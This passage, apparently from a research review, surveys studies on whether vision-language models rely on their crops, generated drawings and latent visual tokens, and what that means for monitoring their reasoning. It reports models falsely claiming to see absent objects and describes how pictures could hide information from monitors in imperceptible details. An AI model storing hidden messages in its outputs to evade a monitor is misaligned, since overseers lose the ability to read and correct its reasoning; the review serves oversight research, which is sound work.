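Researchers have swapped models' crops for irrelevant ones to test whether the models use them. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models on five sets of questions about fine visual detail. Whenever a model requested a crop, the software returned one of the same shape from a random part of the same picture. The table gives accuracy on V*, a test of questions about small objects in large photographs.

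| Model | No tools | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The random crops made almost no difference to the first three models. The other three did far worse, partly because they detected the mismatch and kept requesting new crops. Their text often stated that the crop didn't match the request. Mini-o3 reached its limit on tool calls in 84.8% of attempts. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers made the models answer at the limit, so running out of calls explains only part of the drop.

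To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues compared how strongly the model favoured the correct answer after a real crop and after a random one:

g = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer)

Visual evidence gain = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

For DeepEyes, *g* rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. The gain from using the real crop was only 0.053, so most of the extra confidence came from calling the tool at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *g* rose by an average of 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a random one, so nearly all of the effect came from what the crop showed.

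Even so, Wang and colleagues classed 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts as "calling without looking", mostly because the model was already almost certain before it requested a crop. The figure was 73% for DeepEyes and 35% for Mini-o3. In about 58% of such attempts, the model had already settled on its final answer in the text before the first crop. A monitor that treated the crop as the basis for the answer would be wrong in these cases, but it could often find the decision in the earlier text.

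In an earlier experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared crops with text directly. For *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, they had GPT-4o insert mistakes into a model's written reasoning without changing its crops. Then they kept the original text and replaced the crops with ones from the wrong place. On V*, DeepEyes lost 13.09 percentage points with corrupted text and 1.05 with corrupted crops. Pixel Reasoner lost 8.20 and 1.64.

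This design probably understates how much the crops matter. If the model has already written that the cup in the crop is red, it can answer from that sentence, and replacing the crop afterwards changes little. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping crops while the model was reasoning, and still found almost no effect for DeepEyes.

Models can badly misdescribe their crops. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each model's first crop with one known to contain or lack the object in question. When the object was absent, DeepEyes still claimed to see it 98.8% of the time, and Pixel Reasoner did so 56.9% of the time. But CodeV, whose training rewarded zooming in on the right place, denied seeing the object 87.9% of the time when it was present.

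A monitor that read only the text could not detect these false claims, but one that also saw the crop might catch them easily. This is an advantage of visible steps over hidden states.

When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100% during reinforcement learning, while its accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suspect that the model was learning to answer without zooming, so nothing in its training required it to look at the crop. Wang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that rewards based only on the final answer can't distinguish a useful crop from a useless one. Neither group has isolated the cause by changing only the reward.

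However, training can reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on questions that it could answer better with the correct crop, and rewarded it for skipping the tool when the crop wasn't needed. In 94.5% of the controlled crops, the model correctly recognised whether the object was present.

None of these results shows how o3 uses its crops. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't swap the intermediate pictures or see the token probabilities of OpenAI's closed models.

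### Whether generated drawings affect the answer

Generated drawings can matter much more than crops, at least on mazes. Lu and colleagues gave ThinkMorph 600 mazes on grids from three-by-three to eight-by-eight. It solved 72.2% with its drawings and 24.2% when the researchers made it skip the drawing and continue with its text. When they replaced the drawing with another picture, it solved 23.5% with a blank grey image, 27.3% with a copy of the original maze and 20.3% with random noise. ThinkMorph therefore needed the route in the drawing, since pictures without a route gave little or no help.

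Omitting the drawing changed accuracy by no more than 2 points on jigsaws, charts and a test of visual details. On 41% of the questions in one jigsaw set, ThinkMorph wrote its answer before drawing, and it kept that answer 98% of the time. On V*, omitting the drawings raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%.

The same kind of picture can be essential on one task and contribute nothing on another, and a monitor can't tell which from the picture alone. In nine of 14 combinations of model and test, models did best when they answered immediately, without any reasoning. These results on current tests weaken any argument that models will have to show their visual reasoning.

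Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026), in *How and What to Imagine?*, tried to make a model depend on its drawings. They used BAGEL, the open model that ThinkMorph is based on, and questions about a room seen from two viewpoints. BAGEL learned to draw a panorama that combined the two views. After ordinary training, its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers let it draw the panorama but stopped the answer from attending to it.

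They then trained a version with View Dropout, which hides half of one input view when the model answers but not when it draws the panorama. To recover the missing half, the model has to use the panorama. Blocking the panorama now lowered this version's score by 10.1 points on questions that required comparing the two views.

When the ordinary model answered, 63.6% of its attention to visual material went to the panorama, compared with 65.2% for the View Dropout model. An overseer who relied on attention maps alone would have missed the difference between the models and concluded that both were using their drawings.

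Yang and colleagues also tested whether the panoramas helped an outside model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 56.67% with the two original views alone. Adding correct panoramas rendered from the 3D scene raised its score by 10.83 points. Adding BAGEL's panoramas left its overall score unchanged, improving its answers about distance and direction but making it worse at identifying which object appeared in both views. BAGEL's panoramas nevertheless scored 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the correct ones. A picture can look right but have incorrect details, and a monitor that relied on it would repeat those errors.

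### Few direct tests of monitoring

Most of these experiments measure the faithfulness of the pictures, not their monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows with text models that one doesn't guarantee the other. In a study of hints from authority figures, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed the answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In a study of security flaws, the researchers found relevant internal representations that influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

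Few studies have directly tested the monitoring of multimodal reasoning. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers the first arrangement, in which the model reasons in text about a picture. The researchers used mathematics problems that appeared entirely inside an image and added a misleading hint as text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen answer B. They sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without to measure how far it shifted the model's answers.

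A monitor then read the chain of thought. In one version of the test, the monitor was told there might be a hint and had to judge whether the hint had influenced the model. In the other, the monitor was not told about hints and had to judge whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The second version is closer to real oversight, because developers rarely know in advance what might mislead a model.

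When models had been trained to reason at length, the monitor could often detect the hint if it knew to look for one, but it struggled to tell whether the model had relied on text or the image. These models included the hint in long, fluent explanations that seemed to be based on the image. Models without such training mentioned the hint less often, but their shorter explanations contradicted the image in ways the monitor could spot. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored similarly in a smaller check.

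Hints inside the image usually worked about as well as hints in text and were about as easy to detect. The exception was a subtle hint, a line of debugging output that gave away the rewarded answer. For most models, it had no measurable effect in text but shifted their answers when it appeared in the image. A monitor that reads only text could miss this kind of influence.

Researchers could test what pictures add to oversight by giving one monitor only the text of a chain of thought and another both the text and the pictures, then comparing how much misbehaviour each catches. Until there are good results from such tests, judgements about the value of visible pictures for monitoring rest mostly on inference.

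### How much a picture can hold

Some models generate pictures as sequences of codes from a fixed list, or codebook, much as they choose words from a vocabulary. Suppose a picture consists of 1,024 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries. One token can then carry log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits, and the whole picture can hold up to:

1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits

At 17 bits per token, a paragraph of 130 text tokens can hold up to 2,210 bits, about a sixth as much. Both figures are upper limits, and real text and pictures contain far less because they are partly predictable. Models that generate pictures as continuous values, such as ThinkMorph, may be able to fit more information in each picture.

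The content a viewer cares about may take up very little of the picture's capacity. The shortest corner-to-corner route across an eight-by-eight maze has at least 14 moves. With four possible directions per move, 14 moves take 28 bits. That leaves nearly all of the capacity for line thickness, shading, texture and exact edge positions, which people tend to ignore.

A model could use these details to store information. If every patch had two codes that looked the same to a person, choosing between them would store one bit per patch, or 1,024 bits in all. That is as much as 60 text tokens can carry, enough for a short set of instructions. The maze would still look normal. Text offers fewer such opportunities because swapping one word for another is at least visible to a careful reader.

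There is no evidence that any of these models hides information in its pictures. A result from Lu and colleagues suggests that ThinkMorph depends mainly on what people can see in its drawings. These start as random noise and normally take 49 steps to become clear. Rough drawings made in eight steps from the same noise gave 69.7% accuracy on the mazes, not significantly below the 72.2% for finished ones. If the answer had depended on a code in the fine texture, the rough versions should have done much worse. The test doesn't rule out a code in coarser features, such as the colour of the background.

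### Whether a picture counts as a readable step

Images count as readable steps when measuring NLS depth if the model learned to make them from pictures that people understand. Redwood Research calls reasoning in several media "somewhat more fraught" than reasoning in text, but thinks current systems give little cause for concern. As far as Redwood's researchers know, ChatGPT only transforms pictures it has received and doesn't generate new ones while reasoning. If developers let a model generate pictures while reasoning, its NLS depth wouldn't rise beyond the depth needed to make one picture, as long as the pictures kept their ordinary meaning.

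Even for a single picture, depth depends on what counts as readable. Redwood Research treats many ordinary image generators as shallow because each denoising step does a limited amount of work, learned from human pictures. But nobody could read a route in the first few noisy versions of a maze. If only the finished drawing counts as readable, ThinkMorph's unreadable computation runs through 49 steps.

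The more serious problem is that training could change what the pictures mean. While a model learns to draw, its training usually includes a term that keeps the drawing close to a correct example:

Loss = answer error + λ × picture error

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, λ was 1, so both errors counted equally. If a developer later trains the model only on whether its answers are right, the second term disappears. Training then does not penalize a drawing with a misplaced wall as long as the model still gives the right route. If a faint tint in one corner helps the model answer correctly, training strengthens the tint, whether or not a viewer would notice it.

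Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably cause this kind of drift slowly, because it can strengthen only pictures the model already sometimes draws, and those start out close to human ones. Backpropagation through the picture could cause it much faster. Pictures can consist of continuous values, which don't block the training signal as sampled words do. A 512-by-512-pixel colour picture contains 786,432 numbers, and the training signal could show how to adjust every one of them to make the next step more accurate, but none of those adjustments would have to make sense to a person. Redwood Research would no longer count such pictures as readable.

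Some developers already want this kind of change in latent visual tokens, which carry visual information without producing a picture. *Lantern* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to test whether these tokens can shift from recording how things look to representing only what the task requires. Rewarding only the answer would create the same incentive for visible pictures, though this isn't evidence that they have drifted.

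Making pictures matter more to the answer has a similar risk. View Dropout gives an overseer more reason to read the panorama, but it also makes anything the model can store there more useful to the model. Yang and colleagues limited this incentive by continuing to train the model to produce correct panoramas. As a safeguard for crops, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model when another model could answer the question from its crops alone. That reward would be riskier with generated pictures, because the model could learn to write the answer into the picture in a form that only the other model recognised.

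NLS depth wouldn't detect gradual drift under ordinary reinforcement learning, just as it doesn't detect a written chain of thought turning into private shorthand. A developer could test for this drift by using a separate program to redraw each picture from its visible content, with standard colours and line widths, and then giving the result back to the model. If accuracy fell sharply even though the redrawn route was correct, the model was probably using something in the original that people couldn't see.

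## Reasoning with latent visual tokens

A model that reasons with latent visual tokens produces a few vectors instead of a picture, processes them as if they had come from an image, and then resumes writing text. Producing these vectors takes much less computation than generating a picture, which may take hundreds of tokens, but a monitor cannot view them as it could a picture.

Several groups have built such systems by fine-tuning open vision-language models, mostly Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters. They report better results than reasoning in text. But when other researchers replaced the latent tokens with noise, the models usually got just as many answers right.

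### How Mirage works

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, describe a system called Mirage. Suppose it has to find a safe route through a maze. Its developers prepare a training example in three steps:

1. Software draws the correct route on the maze in red arrows. This drawing is the helper image.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the maze, the answer and the helper image, and writes out reasoning that refers to the helper image at some point.
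3. The model in training encodes the helper image as a set of vectors, one for each patch. Averaging reduces them to *k* vectors, normally four.

Averaging discards a lot. If the helper image has 256 patches, each of the four vectors has to summarise 64 of them.

In stage 1 of training, the model learns to write the text that comes before the helper image, then to produce four hidden states that match the four image vectors, and then to write the rest. If *h*ⱼ is a hidden state and *ê*ⱼ is the image vector it should match, the loss is:

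L_visual = Σⱼ (1 − cos(hⱼ, êⱼ))

Stage 1 loss = L_visual + γ · L_text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and γ was 0.1. While the model learns to write the second part of the text, its input contains the true image vectors rather than its own predictions of them.

Stage 2 drops the visual loss, so the latents no longer have to resemble the helper image. The model produces its own four latents and trains only on the text. The training signal from the later words passes back through the latents and can change them in whatever way makes those words easier to predict.

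With both stages, Mirage solved 58% of the mazes when it also reasoned in text. It solved 52% without stage 1 and 21% without stage 2. More latents did not always help. On a related task, predicting where a series of moves would lead, accuracy fell from 87% with four latents to 75% with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to errors building up from one latent to the next.

They also gave a fine-tuned model the helper image itself, and the model solved nearly all the mazes. If the latents had carried most of what was in that image, Mirage should have come much closer to 100%. Yang and colleagues argue that the latents do hold visual cues, because in a two-dimensional plot they formed a compact cluster close to the image vectors and away from the text. But the plot shows only where the vectors lie, and latents that were nearly identical for every maze would also form a compact cluster.

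### Copying part of the input picture

Helper images are expensive to make, and for many tasks it isn't clear what they should show. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, avoid them by using parts of the original picture as targets. Their system, LVR, trains on 438,000 questions that come with a box around the region needed for the answer. The box picks out the image tokens *v*₁ … *v*_T for that region, and the model learns to reproduce them as hidden states:

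L_LVR = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖hₜ − vₜ‖²

Loss = L_text + λ · L_LVR

When LVR answers a question, it writes a special marker, produces a fixed number of latents and then returns to text. Letting the model decide when to stop, using a learned stopping signal, lowered its accuracy on V*, the test of small details in large photographs, from 81.7% to 39.8%.

A second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and the presence of the markers but does not constrain the latents. Without the reward for markers, the model went back to answering only in text.

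LanteRn, from Viveiros and colleagues, alternates between text and latents. For example, it might write that it needs to read the title on a screen, produce latents for that region, and then state the title. The targets for these latents are averaged features of the region, and LanteRn too drops the targets during reinforcement learning.

### Latents without a fixed visual target

*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, or LIVR (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025), uses no visual targets. It adds 16 new tokens after the question. In the first part of training, only the new tokens can attend to the image, so any visual information in the answer has to pass through them. The loss depends only on whether the answer is right. In the second part, the question and answer can attend to the image again, and the model learns to use it together with the new tokens.

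*Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025) first places a Mull-Token before each step of a worked solution that mixes words and pictures. If the next step is a word, the token's hidden state has to predict it. If the next step is a picture, the hidden state has to match the picture's features. The model then trains on the answer alone, with about 20 Mull-Tokens replacing the worked solution between the question and the answer. A token can end up holding something visual, something verbal or a mixture.

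The systems also differ in how much sequential computation they allow. Mirage, LVR and LanteRn feed each latent back in as the next input, as Coconut does, so each latent adds a forward pass to the longest unreadable chain of computation. LIVR and Mull-Tokens instead add a fixed set of tokens that the model processes all at once, so, like filler tokens, they don't lengthen that chain.

The choice of training target matters to anyone who wants to read the latents:

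| System | What shapes the latents | What a reader could compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | A helper image, then only the text | Features of the helper image, reliably only after stage 1 |
| LVR and LanteRn | A region of the input picture, then rewards for answers | Features of each region, reliably only before reinforcement learning |
| LIVR | Only the answer | Nothing; attention maps show where a token looked |
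| Mull-Tokens | Words and pictures, then only the answer | Words or image features, reliably only after the first stage |

In systems that start training with targets for their latent tokens, the last stage removes those targets. A reader could still check whether a latent is close to the features of the top left corner of the picture, for example, but after that stage the model can use the same vector to represent something else. LIVR's attention maps, like crops, show only which part of the image the model attended to, which Li, Shang and colleagues name as a limitation. Ray and colleagues state that Mull-Tokens can't be decoded directly into anything people can read.

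Ray and colleagues also had the model write an explanation after its Mull-Tokens. Average accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 48.9% for written reasoning alone and 53.9% for Mull-Tokens alone. A monitor can read the explanation, but the answer may have been fixed before the model began writing it.

### How much latents improve accuracy

The table compares three ways of fine-tuning the same base model: on written reasoning, on answers alone, and with latents.

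| System and base model | Task | Written reasoning | Answers alone | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Planning a route through a maze | 47% | 72% | 58% with text, 76% without |
| Mirage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jigsaw | 83% | 87% | 88% |
| Mirage, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Spatial questions about real scenes | 54% | 55% | 64% |
| LIVR, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Three spatial tests from BLINK | 45.4% | 46.4% | 59.5% |
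| Mull-Tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of four spatial benchmarks | 48.9% | 50.9% | 53.9% |

Latents and training on answers alone both beat written reasoning in every row, so written reasoning is a weak baseline for these tasks. The gain over training on answers alone is a better measure of what latents contribute. The largest gain, LIVR's 13 points, is probably too high, because the figures for the other two methods come from another group's experiments. In Li, Shang and colleagues' own comparisons on nine visual tasks, LIVR beat training on answers alone by an average of 6.2 points on the same base model and 3.4 points on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B.

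LVR scored 81.7% on V*, compared with 79.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. V* has only 191 questions, so the difference is five answers. On MMVP, which tests whether a model notices small differences between similar pictures, LVR's lead was wider, 71.7% to 65.7%. The strictest comparison was between LanteRn and a model trained on the same data, with the same markers, that produced ordinary tokens in place of latents. After supervised training, the best version of LanteRn led by one point on held-out questions, 81% to 80%.

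The Mull-Tokens results raise further doubt about how visual these gains are. On BLINK, a collection of perception tests, training on answers alone gave 61.4%. Mull-Tokens scored 66.8% when its training began with words and pictures, and 65.9% when it began with words only. Pictures mattered more on another test about the effects of actions in a scene, where the two versions scored 77.7% and 71.3%.

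### Replacing the latents

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) tested latents with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The cause is the picture and question, the intermediate step is the latents, and the effect is the answer. If the model reasons in its latents, changing the input should change the latents, and changing the latents should change the answer.

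Neither happened much. Across 100 varied questions, LVR's latents were very similar whatever the picture showed, and they became more alike with each step. The same was true of Monet, a system that learns its latents from the hidden states of a teacher model. In tests on mazes, Mirage's latents were hardly distinguishable at any point.

Li, Chen and colleagues then replaced every latent in Monet with one and the same vector, and replaced Mirage's latents with random noise. In May, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, extended this kind of test to LVR, LanteRn and ILVR, which produces several blocks of latents, and repeated it on Monet. They tried noise, zeros, latents taken from an unrelated picture, and skipping the latents altogether. These are some of the results from the two papers:

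| Model | Task | Replacement | Own latents | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | V* | One identical vector | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Monet | HR-Bench-4K (fine detail) | One identical vector | 71.1% | 70.1% |
| Mirage, after stage 2 | Mazes | Noise | 77.0% | 76.2% |
| LVR | V* | No latents | 80% | 81% |
| LanteRn, after reinforcement learning | V* | Latents from another picture | 72% | 71% |
| ILVR | V* | Latents from another picture | 63% | 61% |

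Some replacements did lower accuracy. Mirage fell to 35.5% when its latents were all close to zero, because it began to repeat itself, and ILVR fell to 46% on V* when it had to skip its latents. But these drops may have happened only because the inputs were unlike anything in the model's training. A replacement that leaves accuracy unchanged is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model didn't need the original contents to reach that accuracy. Viveiros and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and in each one, at least one replacement didn't significantly lower accuracy.

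The similarity between latents would be weak evidence without these replacements. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by:

√(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2

This is a fifth of their length, which leaves room for a lot of information. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the latents' contents directly. They wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about objects that Monet had just examined and had it answer from its latents alone. It did worse than models given only the question, but got 76.67% right when it had the picture.

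With noise in place of the latents, Mirage scored 64.5% after its first stage of training and 76.2% after its second. That improvement is almost as large as the one with meaningful latents, so the second stage must have helped mainly through its extra training on text.

### Why models ignore their latents

Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models bypass their latents, which act more like placeholders than a record of visual reasoning. They stress that this finding applies to current methods and is not an argument against latent reasoning in general.

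Li, Chen and colleagues also built an alternative, CapImagine, which describes the intermediate pictures in words. For example, it trains on a sentence describing what a crop shows, while Monet trains on the crop itself. With the same base model, CapImagine scored 85.9% on V* to Monet's 83.3%, and 70.7% on HR-Bench-8K to Monet's 68.0%. When they trained Monet on the same 17,000 filtered examples as CapImagine, it scored 79.6% on V*. This matters for oversight because the readable method was more accurate in this comparison and about as fast.

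CapImagine depended heavily on its text. When another model rewrote the descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This test exaggerates the contrast with latents, because a false description misleads the model, while noise only removes information. A closer equivalent is the version trained with a single marker in place of each description. It scored 82.7%, so by that measure the descriptions added about 3 points.

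Viveiros and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and found two problems, one of which they call latent bypass. Most of these systems learn from crops of the input picture, which contain nothing the model can't already see. Even ideal latents, computed from the correct crop, barely helped. LanteRn scored 79% with them, the same as a model trained with meaningless pause tokens instead.

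To test this explanation, they hid the relevant part of the input picture during training, so that only the latents contained it. The model scored 75% with ideal latents and about 60% when they were replaced. A more natural test used puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. The model saw one shape before and after a rotation and had to apply the same rotation to another shape. The helper image showed the result. The model solved 86% of the puzzles with ideal latents but 26% with noise, which is about chance for four options. A model will use latents if they contain something that is hard to work out from the input.

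The puzzles also exposed the other problem, which Viveiros and colleagues call latent collapse. When the model had to produce its own latents, it solved only 33% of the puzzles, no better than the 34% it reached with pause tokens, because it had learned to use good latents but not to produce them. In the off-the-shelf models, fewer than 4% of latents were closer to their own correct target than to the targets for other questions. This happens partly because errors build up. When the researchers gave LVR correct latents for the first few steps, its later latents came closer to their targets.

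### Markers and forced routes

If the contents of the latents don't matter, something else must explain the accuracy gains. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute them to the markers that open and close each block of latents. To make the contents more likely to matter, they built MVH, a system whose latents varied much more from picture to picture than those of Monet or ILVR. Changing the contents still moved average accuracy by no more than 2.7 points in any of the systems they tested.

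They then took the questions that a model answered correctly with latents but not without them. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, keeping the markers and deleting everything between them preserved 78% to 100% of those correct answers. The models also attended to a narrower part of the image while producing latents than while answering. The markers may work as a learned cue to narrow attention, which would help the model with small details even if the markers don't store them.

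Guo and colleagues also moved latents from one question to another, and the model gave the other question's answer only 5.3% to 12.7% of the time. They note that this is below the 25% expected from guessing, but it is roughly what one would expect if the latents did nothing. A model that ignored the swap and got two thirds of four-option questions right would choose any particular wrong option about 11% of the time.

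The evidence that latents matter is stronger for LIVR. When Li, Shang and colleagues removed its latents, accuracy on an object localization task fell from 83.6% to 76.2%. A model trained with the same extra tokens, but without the training stage that blocks the view of the image, scored 79.5% with or without them. When the models could access the image only through the latents, LIVR scored 70.5% and the other model scored 43.4%, which is about chance.

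CVRR, the system in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026), keeps such a block in place permanently. It runs the picture and question together through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It then runs the hidden states at the question's positions repeatedly through an adapted copy of the last of these layers, which can draw on the image again each time. Before the model answers, CVRR deletes everything else that came from the image, so only the final hidden states can carry visual information to the answer.

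CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, compared with 80.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Under the same restriction, and after retraining, LVR fell from 81.2% to 35.6% and Monet from 79.1% to 36.1%, so their latents evidently could not represent the image on their own.

A model forced to pass information through a vector may be reasoning there, or it may only be passing along conclusions it had already reached. Park and colleagues checked this by training a version that could not look back at the image during the repeated steps. It scored 12.0 points lower on V*, so the repeated steps contribute to the answer.

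### What unused latents mean for oversight

If a latent has no effect on the answer, it can neither hide nor reveal the reasoning behind that answer. A monitor loses little when a model like Monet or LVR switches into latent mode, but decoding the latents doesn't help the monitor and could easily mislead it. For example, a decoder might find a red traffic light in the latents of a driving model that had decided to brake for some other reason. The light would seem to explain the decision even though it played no part in it.

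The replacement tests don't rule out that latents sometimes matter. They measure average accuracy on short questions about pictures, often with a few hundred items or fewer, so they would probably miss a latent that affected one answer in a thousand. They also leave the picture available to the model. Storing information in a latent would be more useful if the model no longer had access to the source of that information.

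The remedies that researchers propose would make latents more important to a model's reasoning. Viveiros and colleagues recommend better methods for producing latents, along with training data in which the intermediate step helps solve the task, such as folding a shape or predicting what a robot will see after it moves. If this succeeds, some of the reasoning that a model now has to do in text or within a single pass could move into the latents, and a monitor that couldn't read them would miss that part.

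How hard the latents would be to read depends on the remedy. CVRR and LIVR make latents necessary without giving them any target, so a reader has nothing to compare them with. Training on helper images at least starts from pictures that people understand, and a developer could keep the visual loss on until training ends. Mirage's accuracy drops from 58% to 21% without stage 2, but keeping the visual loss on may reduce accuracy less than this suggests, because much of that stage's benefit seems to come from training on text.

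Viveiros and colleagues want developers to test for latent bypass whenever they evaluate one of these models. The test would also be useful to overseers before they try to decode the latents. If replacing the latents does not change the model's behaviour, even a perfect translation of them would not explain that behaviour.

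## Reading what image tokens encode

Software has to turn a photograph into image tokens before a vision-language model can answer a question about it. Researchers can now describe most of these tokens in sensible words. Tokens that a model produces itself while it reasons, called latent visual tokens, are harder to read. Success with photographs is only weak evidence that the same methods would work on latent visual tokens.

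### From a photograph to image tokens

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that processes a picture in four steps:

1. Software crops the picture to a square and divides it into 576 patches, in a grid of 24 by 24.
2. A vision encoder called CLIP computes a vector for each patch. Every patch can draw on all the others, so a vector may describe more than its own patch.
3. A small network, the projector, converts each vector to the size the language model uses. The results are the image tokens.
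4. The image tokens go in front of the question, and the whole sequence passes through the language model's layers.

If *v*ᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch *i* and *e*ⱼ is the vector for text token *j*, the language model receives:

[proj(v₁) … proj(v₅₇₆), e₁ … e_M]

Information in the language model moves only from earlier positions to later ones. As Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, point out, image tokens that precede the question therefore can't take in anything from it. They can reveal what the model has registered about a picture, but not what it makes of the question. (Agents that take screenshots as they work are different. A later screenshot comes after the task and the agent's earlier text, so its tokens could in principle take in some of both.)

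An image token need not lie near any word in the vocabulary. A text token enters the model as one of a fixed set of vectors, but the projector can output any vector at all. Its training usually depends only on the text *y* that the model writes about the image:

Loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, image)

As long as the model writes "dog", this loss doesn't push an image token towards the vector for "dog". One patch may also show several things at once. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) shrank objects to fit inside a single patch. The model recognised six of them, and for five of those it also got the colour and the number right, which is more than any single word covers.

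Image tokens are also much longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and the same update turns a long vector much less than a short one. For example, a perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees and one of length 100 by about 0.6 degrees. When Fan and colleagues scaled image tokens down to a hundredth of their size, the early layers changed them much as they change text tokens, and the model understood pictures less well. They infer that the projector produces vectors that already resemble hidden states from the middle layers.

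### Removing tokens and applying the logit lens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Neo, Ong and colleagues investigated where LLaVA-1.5 holds information about an object. They replaced some of a picture's tokens with an average image token and checked whether the model could still identify the object. A model can sometimes guess a missing object from its surroundings, so they used only pictures in which covering the object with noise made the model fail. The table gives the share of correct identifications that the model lost.

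| Tokens replaced | Describing the picture | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those over the object (about 13) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Those over the object and next to it (about 33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The 40 that an attribution method ranked highest | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 at random | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the information is therefore in and around the object's own patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same for three more models and finds that removing these tokens hurts a model's ability to locate an object more than its ability to name it.

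Removing tokens also shows which ones a model doesn't need. About 30% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens are nearly the same for every picture and attract little attention, and Fan and colleagues call them dead. Deleting them raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Another 10% or so attract attention but carry no information specific to the picture, which leaves about 60% that do.

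Removing a token shows whether the answer depends on it, but not what it contains. To read a token's contents, Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer. In 170 pictures with large objects, on average 23.7% of the tokens over an object gave its correct label at the best layer, which was usually around layer 26 of 33. For the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%.

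Those figures are too low in one respect, because only the exact label counted as a match. Over a patterned sweater, the lens gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for a sweater with diamonds and crosses. None of these would match a label such as "person".

The logit lens can mislead in other respects. The output layer predicts the next word, so the lens may return what would follow the content instead of the content itself. For a picture of the printed word "couch", it returned "es" and "potato". It can also return punctuation and function words instead of content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes late-layer image tokens for which the lens returned commas, "a" and "in" until the researchers removed a component common to text. The lens then returned "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" for the same tokens.

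Some words read from image tokens seem to have no function. Neo and colleagues found numbers in background tokens that looked like counts of the objects in the picture. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so they were probably a by-product of the language model's processing.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

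Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compare image tokens with hidden states from real sentences instead of with the vocabulary. They ran almost 3 million short picture descriptions through the language model and stored hidden states from eight of its layers. To read an image token *h*, LatentLens computes its cosine similarity with every stored state *r*:

similarity = (h · r) / (|h| × |r|)

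It returns the five closest words, each with the phrase it came from. A patch of a clock tower, for example, may lie closest to the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

GPT-5 judged each token from the five words and the picture, which had a box around the patch and its neighbours. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. It agreed with the researchers in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% with the logit lens and 32% when tokens were compared with the model's input vocabulary.

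This is a lenient test. After only 100 steps of training, when a projector had barely learned anything, about 12% of its tokens still passed. Of the related words, about two thirds named something visible in the patch, and the others named an associated idea or something elsewhere in the picture. The published rates therefore can't be compared directly:

| Study and method | Models | What counted as a match | Share of tokens | Change by layer |
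|---|---|---|---|---|
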